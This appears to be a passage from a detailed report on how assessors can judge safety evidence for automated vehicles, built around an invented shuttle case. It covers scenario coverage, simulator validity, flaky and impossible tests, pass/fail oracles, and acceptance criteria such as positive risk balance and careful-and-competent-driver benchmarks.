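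The developer needs evidence from outside the list to support the claim that little is missing. This evidence could include traffic recordings, the opinions of people who know the route, and the estimated rate of unseen types. Hawkins and colleagues also describe a systematic search for hazardous scenarios. For each decision the system makes, engineers combine what is really there, what the system believes is there, and each action it could take. For example, a car that wrongly believes a cyclist is on a roundabout may stop unnecessarily, and the vehicle behind may hit it. The same search would identify a shuttle that brakes for a plastic bag.

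The uniformity hypothesis can fail because of a property that nobody recorded. Hawkins and colleagues point out that some sensors can't detect a see-through door, so "door" is too broad a category for an office robot. For a shuttle bus in pedestrian areas, they say children and adults need separate entries. They also warn that too many distinctions make the analysis unmanageable. A developer can defend a broad category by explaining why differences within it shouldn't affect the sensors and showing that results don't vary with those differences. The shuttle's 70 passes with pedestrians behind parked vehicles would be better evidence if the developer had recorded each pedestrian's height.

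Even if a category is sound, it may contain only one easy run. Alexander and colleagues suggest that a developer might want ten different runs in each box, which for the shuttle's 60 boxes would take only 600 of its 4,000 scenarios. Ten passes still rule out only a very poor system. If the runs are independent, a shuttle that fails one time in ten would pass all ten about 35% of the time. The assessor needs to see how many runs each box contains and how difficult they were, and to ask why the most dangerous boxes didn't get more.

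The claim about leftover risk is the hardest to support, because the developer has no test results for what it left out. Alexander and colleagues say it is quite unclear how much confidence a coverage figure below 100% deserves. The developer can at least calculate a worst case by assuming that the system causes an injury every time it meets an untested situation, multiplying by the exposure, and adding up the results for all known omissions. If the total is too high, the developer has to run more tests or keep the system away from those situations.

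### Testing more where the risk is higher

An ordinary coverage percentage gives the plastic bag as much weight as the person in the road. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes a way to spend a limited number of tests on the riskier conditions. Each condition gets a weight according to

weight ∝ severity × exposure × (1 / detectability) × overreliance

Good average results can make people trust the system too much, a danger called overreliance. Conditions that are hard to detect therefore get more weight. An image's score is mainly the sum of the weights of the conditions found in it, and the highest-scoring images go into the test set.

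Hüger asked a language model to suggest risky conditions, reviewed them by hand and kept six. Pedestrians possibly hidden by vehicles got the highest weight, 0.23, followed by night at 0.19. Motion blur got the lowest, 0.05. He then chose 200 of 1,000 street images at random and another 200 by risk score, and ran the same pedestrian detector on both sets.

| | Random images | Highest-risk images |
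|---|---|---|
| Images with a listed condition and a missed pedestrian | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Share of pedestrians missed | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| Images tagged as possibly hidden pedestrians | 15.0% | 61.0% |
| Night images | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Glare images | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Most of the rise from 34.0% to 98.5% follows from how Hüger counts failures. A missed pedestrian counts only if the image contains a listed condition, and 634 of the 1,000 images contained none. A typical random sample could therefore score at most about 37%, however badly the detector did. The detector also missed most pedestrians in both sets. The experiment shows that the method selects images with the chosen conditions, but it is weak evidence that the method finds failures random testing would miss. Hüger warns against treating the percentage as an unbiased measure of general performance.

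A more serious problem with copying the method is that Hüger identified hidden, distant and crowded pedestrians from the output of a detector, which may share the weaknesses of the system under test. If both fail to detect anyone in an image, the image gets no points for these conditions, so the worst failures could drop out of the test set. People or an independent system should label at least a sample of the images.

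Weighting can't make up for missing data either. The collection contained only two night images, and the method selected both. It selected none of the three glare images. Hüger gave glare a lower weight partly because it was scarce in the collection, so the lack of glare data became a reason to test glare less. A developer should estimate exposure from the road where the system will operate.

Hüger's reporting rule seems more useful than his main result. It has the developer publish its results and name each risky condition for which there is too little evidence. For future work, he also recommends adding random samples and minimum quotas for each condition. That makes sense because, as Alexander and colleagues note, a developer who could rank every situation perfectly by difficulty would already know roughly where all the faults are.

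### Narrowing the ODD instead

A developer can also close a gap by narrowing the ODD. If the shuttle doesn't run in snow, its developer no longer has to show that it drives well in snow. Under the 2022 EU regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of the ODD, but the vehicle must recognise those limits, anticipate when it is about to cross them, and stop safely at the boundary. Hawkins and colleagues also require an argument that the system stays safe outside its intended domain.

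An exclusion therefore works only if the vehicle can detect the excluded condition in time or somebody else can prevent it. A clock is enough to keep the shuttle off the road after dark. But a developer can't exclude children hidden behind parked vans, because the shuttle would have to detect the child to determine that it had left its ODD. Too many exclusions also make the service less useful and may cause frequent stops that create new risks.

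The limits can also change during a trip. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a passenger shuttle whose long-range sensors fail. It uses its short-range sensors to continue at low speed and take its passengers to a safe place.

### What to do about the three empty boxes

The shuttle's 4,000 scenarios never include a lorry at three of the four T-junction shapes. The developer might reply that all four shapes are the same junction facing different ways, so the lorry runs at one represent the others. The assessor can partly check this using the results already in the file for cars, bicycles and pedestrians, which appear at every shape. If the shuttle handled them equally well whichever way the junction faced, that gives the argument some support. But the real junctions may differ in width, which matters particularly for lorries because they need more room to turn. They may also differ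 in where cars are parked, and the direction a junction faces affects whether a low sun blinds the camera.

The developer also couldn't use the road trial to argue that such meetings are too rare to matter. Suppose the trial recorded 30 of them in 60,000 km, or 500 per million kilometres. If every meeting caused an injury, there would be 500 injuries per million kilometres, when the safety claim allows fewer than one. To keep injuries from these meetings to a tenth of that limit, the shuttle could injure someone in at most one meeting in 5,000. Thirty meetings with a supervisor on board can't show that. Rarity alone would be enough only if the shuttle met a lorry at these junctions less than once every 10 million km. With the hundredfold margin that Alexander and colleagues suggest, the estimate would have to be once per billion kilometres. A 60,000 km trial is too short to support either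 figure, even if no lorry had appeared.

The town could ban lorries from the three junctions while the shuttle is running. That would prevent most encounters between them, but fire engines and lost delivery drivers would still come through. The shuttle would have to notice them early and wait somewhere safe, and the developer would have to test that too. Waiting is easier than turning beside a lorry, so the ban might still be worthwhile.

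Testing each of the three empty boxes with ten varied runs would add only 30 runs, less than 1% of the number already in the file. Leaving them empty is therefore hard to justify under any meaning of "reasonable", and the assessor should ask the developer to fill them. The runs should include articulated lorries that turn across the shuttle's path. If the simulator can't reproduce how such a lorry turns, the developer needs track tests instead. If the shuttle fails, the developer should also recheck the 12 lorry boxes already counted as covered, because the fault may affect how the shuttle handles lorries everywhere.

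## Whether a passed test can be believed

Suppose the developer runs the 30 missing lorry tests and the shuttle passes them all. Those passes are evidence about the real shuttle only if several other things are true:

- The simulator resembles the route in whatever respects affect the result.
- The test oracle correctly decides which runs count as passes.
- The shuttle would pass again if somebody repeated the run.
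- A good shuttle could have passed the test, and a bad one could have failed it.
- The software in the test is the version that will carry passengers.
- The developer didn't adjust the shuttle until it passed these particular tests.

A pass looks the same in the file whether or not these things are true, so the assessor has to ask about each of them.

### Comparing the simulator with the track

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. A simulator that is easier than real driving creates false confidence, because the vehicle passes tests that it would fail on the road. A simulator can also create false alarms, when the vehicle fails only because of a fault in the simulation. False alarms waste time, but engineers investigate failures and often find the cause.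 Few people investigate a pass, so false confidence can last until the vehicle is in service.

A developer can check a simulator part by part. To check the simulated camera, the developer can record a real scene, rebuild it in the simulator, and run the shuttle's detection software on both to see whether it finds the same pedestrians. That matters more than whether the two images look alike to a person. To check the vehicle model, the developer can give the real and simulated shuttles the same commands and compare where they stop. But small errors in separate parts can combine, so the developer also needs paired runs, which put the same software through the same scenario on the track and in the simulator.

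Suppose the shuttle's developer stages 50 deliberately difficult runs on the track and repeats each one in the simulator.

| | Fails in the simulator | Passes in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on the track | 8 | 2 |
| Passes on the track | 0 | 40 |

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for tables like this one, with routine scenarios separated from those close to the pass/fail limit. An error of 20 cm in the stopping distance makes no difference if the shuttle stops 5 m short of a dummy, but it can turn a collision into a pass if the simulated shuttle stops 10 cm short. Such comparisons seem to be rare. Of the 235 studies, 132 compared simulation directly with reality, but only eight reported pass/fail rates or how often the automated system disengaged. An assessor could easily receive a long validation report that compares images, speeds and trajectories but not pass/fail results.

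### A model car and its simulated copy

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025) compared the verdicts of real and simulated tests, using a model car on indoor tracks. They tested an end-to-end (single-model) system that uses a camera, and a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. Each system drove in reality, in full simulation, and in two set-ups where the real car received either simulated sensor data or mixed data (real sensor data with virtual objects added). The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

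| System and course | Real | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
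| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

For the end-to-end system, the simulator was far too strict on the hard course and far too lenient in the unfamiliar room, so it was not consistently either one, even for a single driving system.

The modular system failed half its real runs on the hard course and none of the simulated ones. To find out why, the researchers bypassed the sensor and gave the planning software the obstacles' exact positions. The car then passed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The failures had come from the sensing, which the simulator had made unrealistically clean.

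The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. With the same throttle commands it travelled 30% too far, and its turning radius was 45% too small to the left but only 14% too small to the right. The researchers suspect someone calibrated the model on right turns. Yet once they removed the sensing problem, the simulated car followed nearly the same path as the real one. The size of a simulator's errors therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much they affect the verdict.

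The experiment used a small car and few runs, so the percentages don't carry over to a shuttle. Mixed data matched the real number of failures in all six comparisons, which is encouraging, but the method needs a real vehicle and precise tracking, so a developer probably couldn't use it for 4,000 scenarios.

### What the shuttle's eight failures stand for

In the shuttle's invented paired runs, the simulator reproduced 80% of the track failures and raised no false ones. If it does equally well across the 4,000 scenarios, then

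real failures ≈ simulated failures / share reproduced = 8 / 0.8 = 10

About two of the 3,992 passes would be failures in reality, though nobody knows which two. The pass rate would fall from 99.8% to 99.75%, which hardly matters.

The correction is uncertain because it rests on only ten track failures. The true share of failures that the simulator catches could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the eight simulated failures could stand for anything between 8 and 18 real ones. Even a very low rate of false alarms could make the correction wrong. If the simulator wrongly failed one good run in 500, that alone would produce about eight failures, so all the recorded ones could be false. Forty paired passes can't rule out such a low rate, but the developer can stage the eight failed scenarios on the track to check whether the failures are real.

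The correction breaks down completely for failures that the simulator can't produce. Suppose the real shuttle fails when mud covers part of its camera lens, but the simulated lens is always clean. The developer would have to correct each kind of failure separately:

real failures = sum over all kinds of (simulated failures of that kind / share of that kind reproduced)

For mud, this gives 0/0, which is undefined. If the same 4,000 scenarios would produce 20 mud failures in reality, the true total is about 30, but the simulator still shows eight. As with the see-through vans, running the simulator more often won't help. The modular car's sensing failures were of this kind. The car had no failures in eight simulated runs, so no correction factor could have recovered the four real ones.

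The 80% is an average over the problems that occurred on the track, so it accounts for mud on the lens only if the track tests included it. The developer has to list what the simulator leaves out and test those things another way.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes running each test in two simulators and giving more weight to results on which they agree. This could expose a fault in one simulator, but not a fault they share. If both model the camera lens as clean, they would agree and both be wrong about how the system performs when the lens is dirty.

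### What the UN rules ask of a simulator

Lambertenghi and colleagues report that UN guidelines on testing automated vehicles recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of a simulator beyond the scenarios compared. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, has a virtual-testing protocol that combines a check of the simulation model with physical tests. The protocol allows idealised perception, meaning that the simulated car can be given the position of every object. This is reasonable for testing how a car brakes and steers, but a test with idealised perception would have missed all four of the modular car's failures.

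A proposal of 10 June 2026 would add a paragraph to the new UN rules on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The paragraph would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the simulator and its models of the sensors, vehicle and traffic) and identify its limitations. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal as under informal review, so an assessor should check the final text before relying on it.

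Such a rule would help with the muddy lens. If the developer has to write "the simulated lens is always clean", the assessor knows not to use simulated passes as evidence about mud. But the rule can't reveal limitations the developer hasn't noticed, so the assessor should still ask for paired runs. The rules on testing may change again. In October 2026 the European Commission listed generating evidence for safety cases among the matters that need further consideration in the next phase, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

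### Running the same test again

Engineers call a test flaky if it can pass on one run and fail on another with the same software. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on how failure was defined. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA, an open driving simulator, were potentially flaky. Possible causes include physics calculations, image rendering and programs running at the same time, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026).

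Even 1% would matter for the shuttle, because it would mean 40 flaky scenarios. If each failed one run in five, running the list once would produce eight failures on average. All eight recorded failures could then come from these 40 scenarios, and the other 32 would have passed by luck. If the developer reran only the eight failures and recorded any pass as final, the file would show one or two failures, but the shuttle would be no safer. Discarding flaky tests, as the 2022 researchers did when building their dataset, would remove all eight failures from the file.

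The developer should therefore run the whole set several times and report every result. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) recommends that testers at least find out where the variation between runs is small enough to tolerate. A 10 cm variation in the shuttle's path is harmless on an empty street but not when the shuttle is passing a cyclist.

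Repeated runs give a sound estimate of the failure rate only if they don't affect one another. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) separates random variation from variation caused by something left over from an earlier run, and suggests removing the second kind by starting every test from exactly the same state. That makes the results easier to interpret, but a real shuttle runs all day. If its software slows down after six hours, restarting it before each test would hide the fault, so the developer also needs some long runs.

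### Tests that are impossible or too easy

A vehicle can also fail a test that no vehicle could pass. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Changwen Li, Joseph Sifakis and two colleagues, gives several examples from tools that generate dangerous traffic. One tool, AV-Fuzzer, produced 192 accidents, and a manual review attributed 151 of them to the other vehicles. Another method started the other vehicles at random positions and kept them at a constant speed, and they were to blame for all 1,109 accidents. Counting such accidents against the tested vehicle makes it look worse than it is.

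It can be hard to tell whether a test is impossible to pass. Suppose a child steps out 3 m in front of the shuttle while it is travelling at 20 km/h. If the shuttle reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², it needs nearly 5 m to stop, so it will hit the child however good its software is. At 10 km/h it would need only 1.6 m. The test is therefore impossible if it starts when the child appears, but perhaps not if it starts while the shuttle is approaching the parked van and can still slow down.

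This is a good reason not to delete such tests. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that human drivers reduce the risk from other people's unreasonable behaviour before anything happens. They would score these collisions by severity, so a shuttle that had slowed down would score better than one that hadn't. A developer who wants to discount a failure as unavoidable should have to show that no sensible earlier decision would have prevented it.

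Tests can also be too easy. In one example from *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, two vehicles approach a merge at the same speed. If one is more than 10 m further from the merge, they won't collide even if the tested vehicle ignores the other. The paper therefore treats a scenario as irrelevant unless the vehicle has to change its speed to pass.

The shuttle's developer could check for this by replaying every scenario with a dummy shuttle that never changes speed. If the dummy passes 3,000 of the 4,000 tests, and the real shuttle's eight failures are all among the other 1,000, the shuttle failed 0.8% of the tests that required a reaction, compared with 0.2% of all 4,000. The tests that the dummy passes still matter, because the real shuttle could fail them by reacting unnecessarily. For example, it should carry on when a plastic bag blows across the road, and would fail the test if it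 braked hard.

### When a pass says little about similar tests

A vehicle that passes a hard version of a test can still fail an easier one, though testers often assume it won't. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots in four kinds of traffic conflict, and five of the eight did this. For example, an autopilot might merge safely in front of a nearby car but fail when the car was further away. In the kinds of conflict where this happened, it affected between 1.7% and 7.3% of the tests.

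They also checked whether a successful run showed that the vehicle could cope with every state it passed through. CARLA's autopilot crossed a junction safely after starting at 5 m/s. When they restarted it partway through that run, at the speed it had reached and with the other car in the same place, it accelerated less and collided. None of the eight autopilots was consistent across such restarts when accelerating, and only one was when braking. Earlier work cited in the paper found that autopilots could pass a test but fail it when only the scene's orientation on the map changed. This weakens the shuttle developer's argument that its four T-junction shapes are the same junction facing different ways.

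The paper concludes that strong enough safety guarantees are impossible unless developers design autopilots to be consistent in these ways. That seems too strong for the shuttle. The experiments tested free autopilots in simulators, and only in simple conflicts under normal conditions. Commercial systems may be more consistent. Restarting an autopilot partway through a manoeuvre may itself cause some of the inconsistency, because the software has no record of how the other car was moving.

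An inconsistent vehicle could still be safe if it failed rarely enough. But its developer would have to test easy cases as well as hard ones, because passing the hard ones wouldn't show that it could pass the easy ones. For the shuttle, the assessor should want to see passes at several speeds and distances close to those in each critical test.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

Traffic rules can conflict with safety, which makes it hard to write a good oracle. Suppose the shuttle crosses a solid white line to avoid a child. An oracle that checks traffic rules would fail it, while one that checks only for collisions would pass it even if an oncoming cyclist had to brake hard.

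Myers and Saigol use two kinds of rule. Prescriptive rules must always hold, and a single violation fails the whole system. For example, the vehicle must not collide with anyone when all other road users behave reasonably. Risk-based rules cover things that may happen occasionally, such as leaving too small a gap. Each run gets a severity score for these, and the verdict depends on the scores from many runs. Breaking a traffic rule fails the system if everybody else behaves reasonably, but otherwise only adds to the severity score.

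Under this scheme, a system can avoid a prescriptive failure and still not pass, because its total severity score may be too high. The next section discusses how much severity to tolerate. The shuttle's file contains only passes and failures, so the assessor can't see how many of the passes were narrow. Someone also has to define reasonable behaviour for each scenario, and two people might disagree about what is reasonable when a child runs after a ball.

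Myers and Saigol's software applies the rules to saved records of each run. An assessor who disagrees with a rule can therefore change it and rescore all 4,000 scenarios without running them again, as long as the developer saved the necessary data.

The problem is harder for ships. In *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, a conference paper from the ship-certification company DNV, Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) point out that the international rules for avoiding collisions use terms such as "ample time" and "good seamanship". The rules' writers left these terms flexible so that they would fit many situations. Researchers have tried to turn them into formal logic or into penalty points for encounters with a single ship, but Vasanthan and colleagues say this remains difficult.

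It describes an automated method in which a simulator runs an encounter, an oracle scores it, and a search program uses the scores to choose further encounters where the system seems weak. This allows far more tests than people could judge by hand. But if the oracle wrongly scores late turns as made in "ample time", the search will also steer away from encounters that produce late turns.

Vasanthan and colleagues therefore want human testers to review the overall results, look into odd ones and spot-check individual cases. This is sensible, although they don't report testing how many wrong verdicts such checks catch. If 20 of the shuttle's 3,992 passes were wrong, someone who watched 100 passes chosen at random would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the wrong ones. It would be better to watch the 100 passes in which the shuttle came closest to hitting something, plus a random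 sample in case the oracle measured the distances wrongly. Experts can also judge the same run differently, so two of them should score some runs separately.

### The tested version and the known tests

Testing can take months, and the software usually changes in the meantime. Suppose the shuttle's developer ran 3,000 scenarios on version 7, repaired several faults, and ran the last 1,000 on version 8, which it wants to put into service. Neither version has passed 3,992 scenarios on its own, and the repairs may have broken something that worked in version 7.

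Developers can easily rerun the 3,000 scenarios, but not a 60,000 km road trial. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for methods that identify which evidence a change affects, so that developers don't have to repeat every test or assume that all the old results still hold. Identifying the affected evidence may be easy for a change to the door controls, but it is much harder for a retrained driving model, which might respond differently to almost anything. The simulator changes too, and paired runs with an old camera model don't validate a new one. The assessor should therefore ask for the versions of the shuttle's software, its sensors and the simulator alongside each result. A later section covers updates after approval.

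The passes also mean less if the developer kept repairing the shuttle until it passed. As Koopman and colleagues warned, this removes only the faults that those tests can find. Likewise, if the developer adjusted the simulator until it matched the 50 paired track runs, the match is little evidence of how well it would predict the next run. Lambertenghi and colleagues advise keeping evaluation data separate from the data used to train or calibrate the driving system or the simulator.

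A developer can measure how much of its pass rate comes from tuning by writing 500 new variants of the old scenarios, with different speeds, positions and clothing, and running them before repairing anything. The variants have to differ in ways that matter. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a case in which a tool reported 52 accidents, but only four were distinct and the rest differed in irrelevant details. At its recorded failure rate of 0.2%, the shuttle should fail about one of the 500 variants. If it fails ten, the 99.8% pass rate mostly reflects repairs to known tests. An assessor can also run hidden tests, which a later section covers, but the developer has little excuse for leaving its own test of new variants out of the file. Once the developer has repaired the ten failures, the 500 variants are known tests too, and it will need new ones to measure the pass rate again.

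## What counts as a good enough result

Suppose the assessor trusts every verdict in the shuttle's file and accepts that the shuttle passed 3,992 of 4,000 scenarios. The assessor still needs a standard for judging whether that is good enough, and several are in use.

### From a passed test to an acceptable system

A pass means the shuttle met the condition for one test. A pass rate is the share of tests the shuttle passed, so it depends on which tests the developer chose to run. An acceptance criterion is the level of risk or performance the shuttle must meet before it can enter service, such as fewer than one injury per million kilometres.

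A vehicle can pass a test and still hit someone. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, a fully automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. A shuttle that hits a hidden pedestrian at 20 km/h instead of 40 km/h would meet that requirement. The requirement is reasonable if no vehicle could have stopped in time, but someone who sees only the pass rate may assume nobody was hit.

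Pass conditions can also contain decisions about who bears a risk. Suppose another vehicle cuts in front of a shuttle travelling 30 km/h faster. Under the regulation, a shuttle with standing passengers must avoid the collision only if impact is more than 1.9 seconds away. A vehicle with belted passengers must avoid it with as little as 0.94 seconds left. The times differ mainly because the regulation assumes gentler braking for standing passengers, who might fall. When the collision would be with a pedestrian or cyclist, the regulation assumes hard braking in both vehicles.

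A 99.8% pass rate is compatible with almost any injury rate unless the assessor also knows how often the system will face the tested situations and how likely a failure is to injure someone. The regulation leaves the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of technology. The assessor therefore has to judge the criteria as well as the results.

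### A fixed rate of harm

The simplest criterion is a maximum rate. A footnote in the regulation gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The European Commission's amendment of March 2026 didn't change the annex that contains this figure.

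The shuttle's developer claims fewer than one injury per million kilometres, which is hard to compare with the EU limit on deaths per hour. If the shuttle averages 15 km/h, that limit is equivalent to one death per 150 million kilometres. A shuttle that injured one person per million kilometres would meet it only if no more than one injury in 150 was fatal.

A limit on deaths per hour also favours slow vehicles. At 15 km/h, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is 6.7 deaths per billion kilometres, but at 100 km/h it is one. A slower shuttle could therefore cause more deaths over the same route and still meet the limit.

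A fixed rate is clear and treats every developer alike. Checking whether a system meets it requires a record of harm over enough hours of operation, and the next section shows how much driving that takes. In its consultation on draft safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government decided against a numerical target, partly because it expected there would be too few self-driving vehicles on British roads in the short to medium term to tell whether they met it.

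### Safer than which driver?

Many developers compare their vehicles with human drivers instead. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the usual criterion, positive risk balance, which requires the automated vehicle to be safer than a human-driven one. People typically measure this by the death rate, though the paper recommends including injuries and checking whether vulnerable road users face more risk.

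The evidence would be a comparison of crash rates on similar roads. *Automated vehicles* cites Waymo's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million miles travelled without a human driver up to January 2025. It found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers, 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. These reductions are large, but the figures come from Waymo and cover its own vehicles on American roads.

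Whether a result is good enough can depend heavily on which drivers the developer chooses for comparison. Suppose that drivers in the shuttle's town injure two people per million kilometres on average, but careful and competent ones injure 0.8. The average is higher because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A shuttle that injured one person per million kilometres would injure half as many people as the average driver, but 25% more than a careful and competent one.

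The new UN rules use the stricter comparison. According to *Automated vehicles*, the draft UN regulation required in general terms that the system be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for at least this standard, and for safer roads overall than there would be without the vehicles. The government published a draft of the principles on 17 June 2026. According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the consultation ran until 9 September, and the final statement is due to go before Parliament in 2027.

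The draft requires vehicles to drive at least as well as careful and competent drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence considered this standard too low for machines that never get tired. Others feared that a higher standard would delay vehicles that could save lives, and companies said that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. In public workshops, people accepted the benchmark more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard.

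Nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers, because accident statistics don't separate them from other drivers. The British draft therefore relies mainly on behaviours that an examiner can test, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners.

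The British government reasons that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a group, be as safe as those drivers. Inferring safety from good behaviour works fairly well for people, because someone who handles a busy junction well will almost certainly recognise a bus. The inference is weaker for a machine, since some autopilots pass a hard test and then fail an easier one. Good behaviour in a test is useful evidence, but the assessor also needs to know how often the vehicle does something that no examiner thought to test for.

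### Standards that compare something else

British health and safety law has long required employers to reduce risks until they are, in engineers' terms, "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer meets the standard by listing the safety measures it considered and showing that any it rejected would have cost far more than they were worth. Suppose an extra side camera costs €5,000 and would prevent 0.1 injuries per million kilometres. A shuttle driving 240 km a day would cover 876,000 km in ten years, so the camera would cost about €57,000 per injury prevented. The developer should probably fit it if the injuries are serious, but perhaps not if they are bruises.

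This standard keeps developers under pressure to improve a vehicle even after it outperforms human drivers. But a vehicle could still be too dangerous after its developer has made every affordable improvement, so British regulators usually combine the standard with an upper limit on risk.

French railway engineers use another principle, that a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. An assessor would apply it using the old system's safety record. If the shuttle replaces a bus with a professional driver, the assessor should compare it with that bus, which may be much safer than an average car. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that even if robotaxis were as safe as cars with human drivers, they could increase deaths by drawing passengers away from public transport, which is far safer.

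Car industry standards and many developers use "absence of unreasonable risk" as their safety criterion. The standard ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, restate this as a requirement that the developer prove the remaining risk is acceptable by such concepts. The definition lets assessors consider fairness and public opinion, but it doesn't specify whose moral concepts count or what evidence would be enough.

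The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk much more narrowly, as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A developer could therefore show that a system is free of unreasonable risk in this sense by comparing averages. An assessor who reads "free of unreasonable risk" in a safety case should ask which definition the developer used.

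Applying the phrase to each hazard separately can also hide a high total risk. Koopman and Widen report that the car industry tends to call a vehicle safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. But 200 hazards that each caused 0.01 injuries per million kilometres would together cause two injuries per million kilometres, twice what the shuttle developer's claim allows.

### Two difficult cases

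Suppose human drivers in some region kill 100 people a year, four of them wheelchair users. A fleet of automated vehicles would kill 50, eight of them wheelchair users. A second fleet would also halve deaths and wouldn't endanger any group in particular, but it would occasionally fail in ways that any human driver would avoid. Koopman and Widen describe a real failure like this, in which a robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it.

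| Criterion | Deaths halved, but doubled among wheelchair users | Deaths halved, with failures any human would avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of harm | Passes if the total is below the limit | Passes if the total is below the limit |
| Safer than the average driver | Passes | Passes |
| Careful and competent driver | Likely to fail if judged by behaviour towards wheelchair users | Fails if judged by behaviour, may pass if judged by crash rate |
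| As low as reasonably practicable | Fails if a repair is affordable | Fails if a repair is affordable |
| As good as the existing system | Passes overall | Passes overall |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Passes the EU definition, depends on moral views under ISO 26262 | Passes the EU definition, depends on moral views under ISO 26262 |

It seems reasonable to require the developer to repair the fault that endangers wheelchair users before the first fleet is deployed, unless the repair would take years. The fleet would lead to four more deaths among wheelchair users each year, but 54 fewer among other people. On these figures, each month of delay would lead to about four more deaths overall, which is a strong argument for deployment if the only choice is between this fleet and none. But wheelchair users would bear an extra risk that they hadn't agreed to, and the developer may be able to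 repair the fault. If the vehicles recognise wheelchairs too late, better training data might help. A new fleet also usually starts small and replaces few human drivers, so a short delay would lead to far fewer than four extra deaths a month. The predicted halving of deaths may be uncertain too.

The British draft addresses this case in its sixth principle, which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The accompanying discussion is stricter and rejects improving overall safety at the expense of any group. Doubling deaths among wheelchair users would violate either version, but a 5% increase might violate only the stricter one. The EU regulation has no such general principle, though it lists wheelchair users among the road users a vehicle may have to detect. It also forbids manufacturers to prioritise protecting people inside the vehicle over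 protecting people outside it.

An overall injury rate is unlikely to reveal extra risk to a small group. If only 100 of the shuttle's 10,000 recorded encounters involved wheelchair users, the developer has far too few to measure an injury rate for them. The developer can still compare how early the shuttle detects wheelchair users and people on foot in the same places. If the shuttle detects wheelchair users two seconds later, the assessor has good reason to worry before anyone gets hurt.

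The second fleet is harder to judge. Its foolish mistakes are a concern mainly because of what they reveal about the system. A death from such a mistake is no worse for the victim than any other death, and human drivers make foolish mistakes too. But a vehicle that drives into the back half of a bus may have similar trouble with trailers, trams or long loads, which makes its measured average a less reliable guide to how it will do on a route with more of them. The developer should have to explain the failure and test related cases, even if the overall rate looks excellent.

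### Koopman and Widen's case against a single average

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that "safer than a human driver" is too superficial a test of whether a vehicle is safe enough. Its objections include that a fair human baseline is hard to find and that overall risk could fall while some people face more of it.

Another objection is that a vehicle could improve safety overall while breaking the law. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a hypothetical vehicle that rolls through stop signs when it detects no traffic or pedestrians at the junction. Even if this prevented enough rear-end collisions to improve safety overall, the vehicle might hit a pedestrian it hadn't detected, and its maker could be liable for negligent driving. A real driving system rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which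 led to a recall in the United States.

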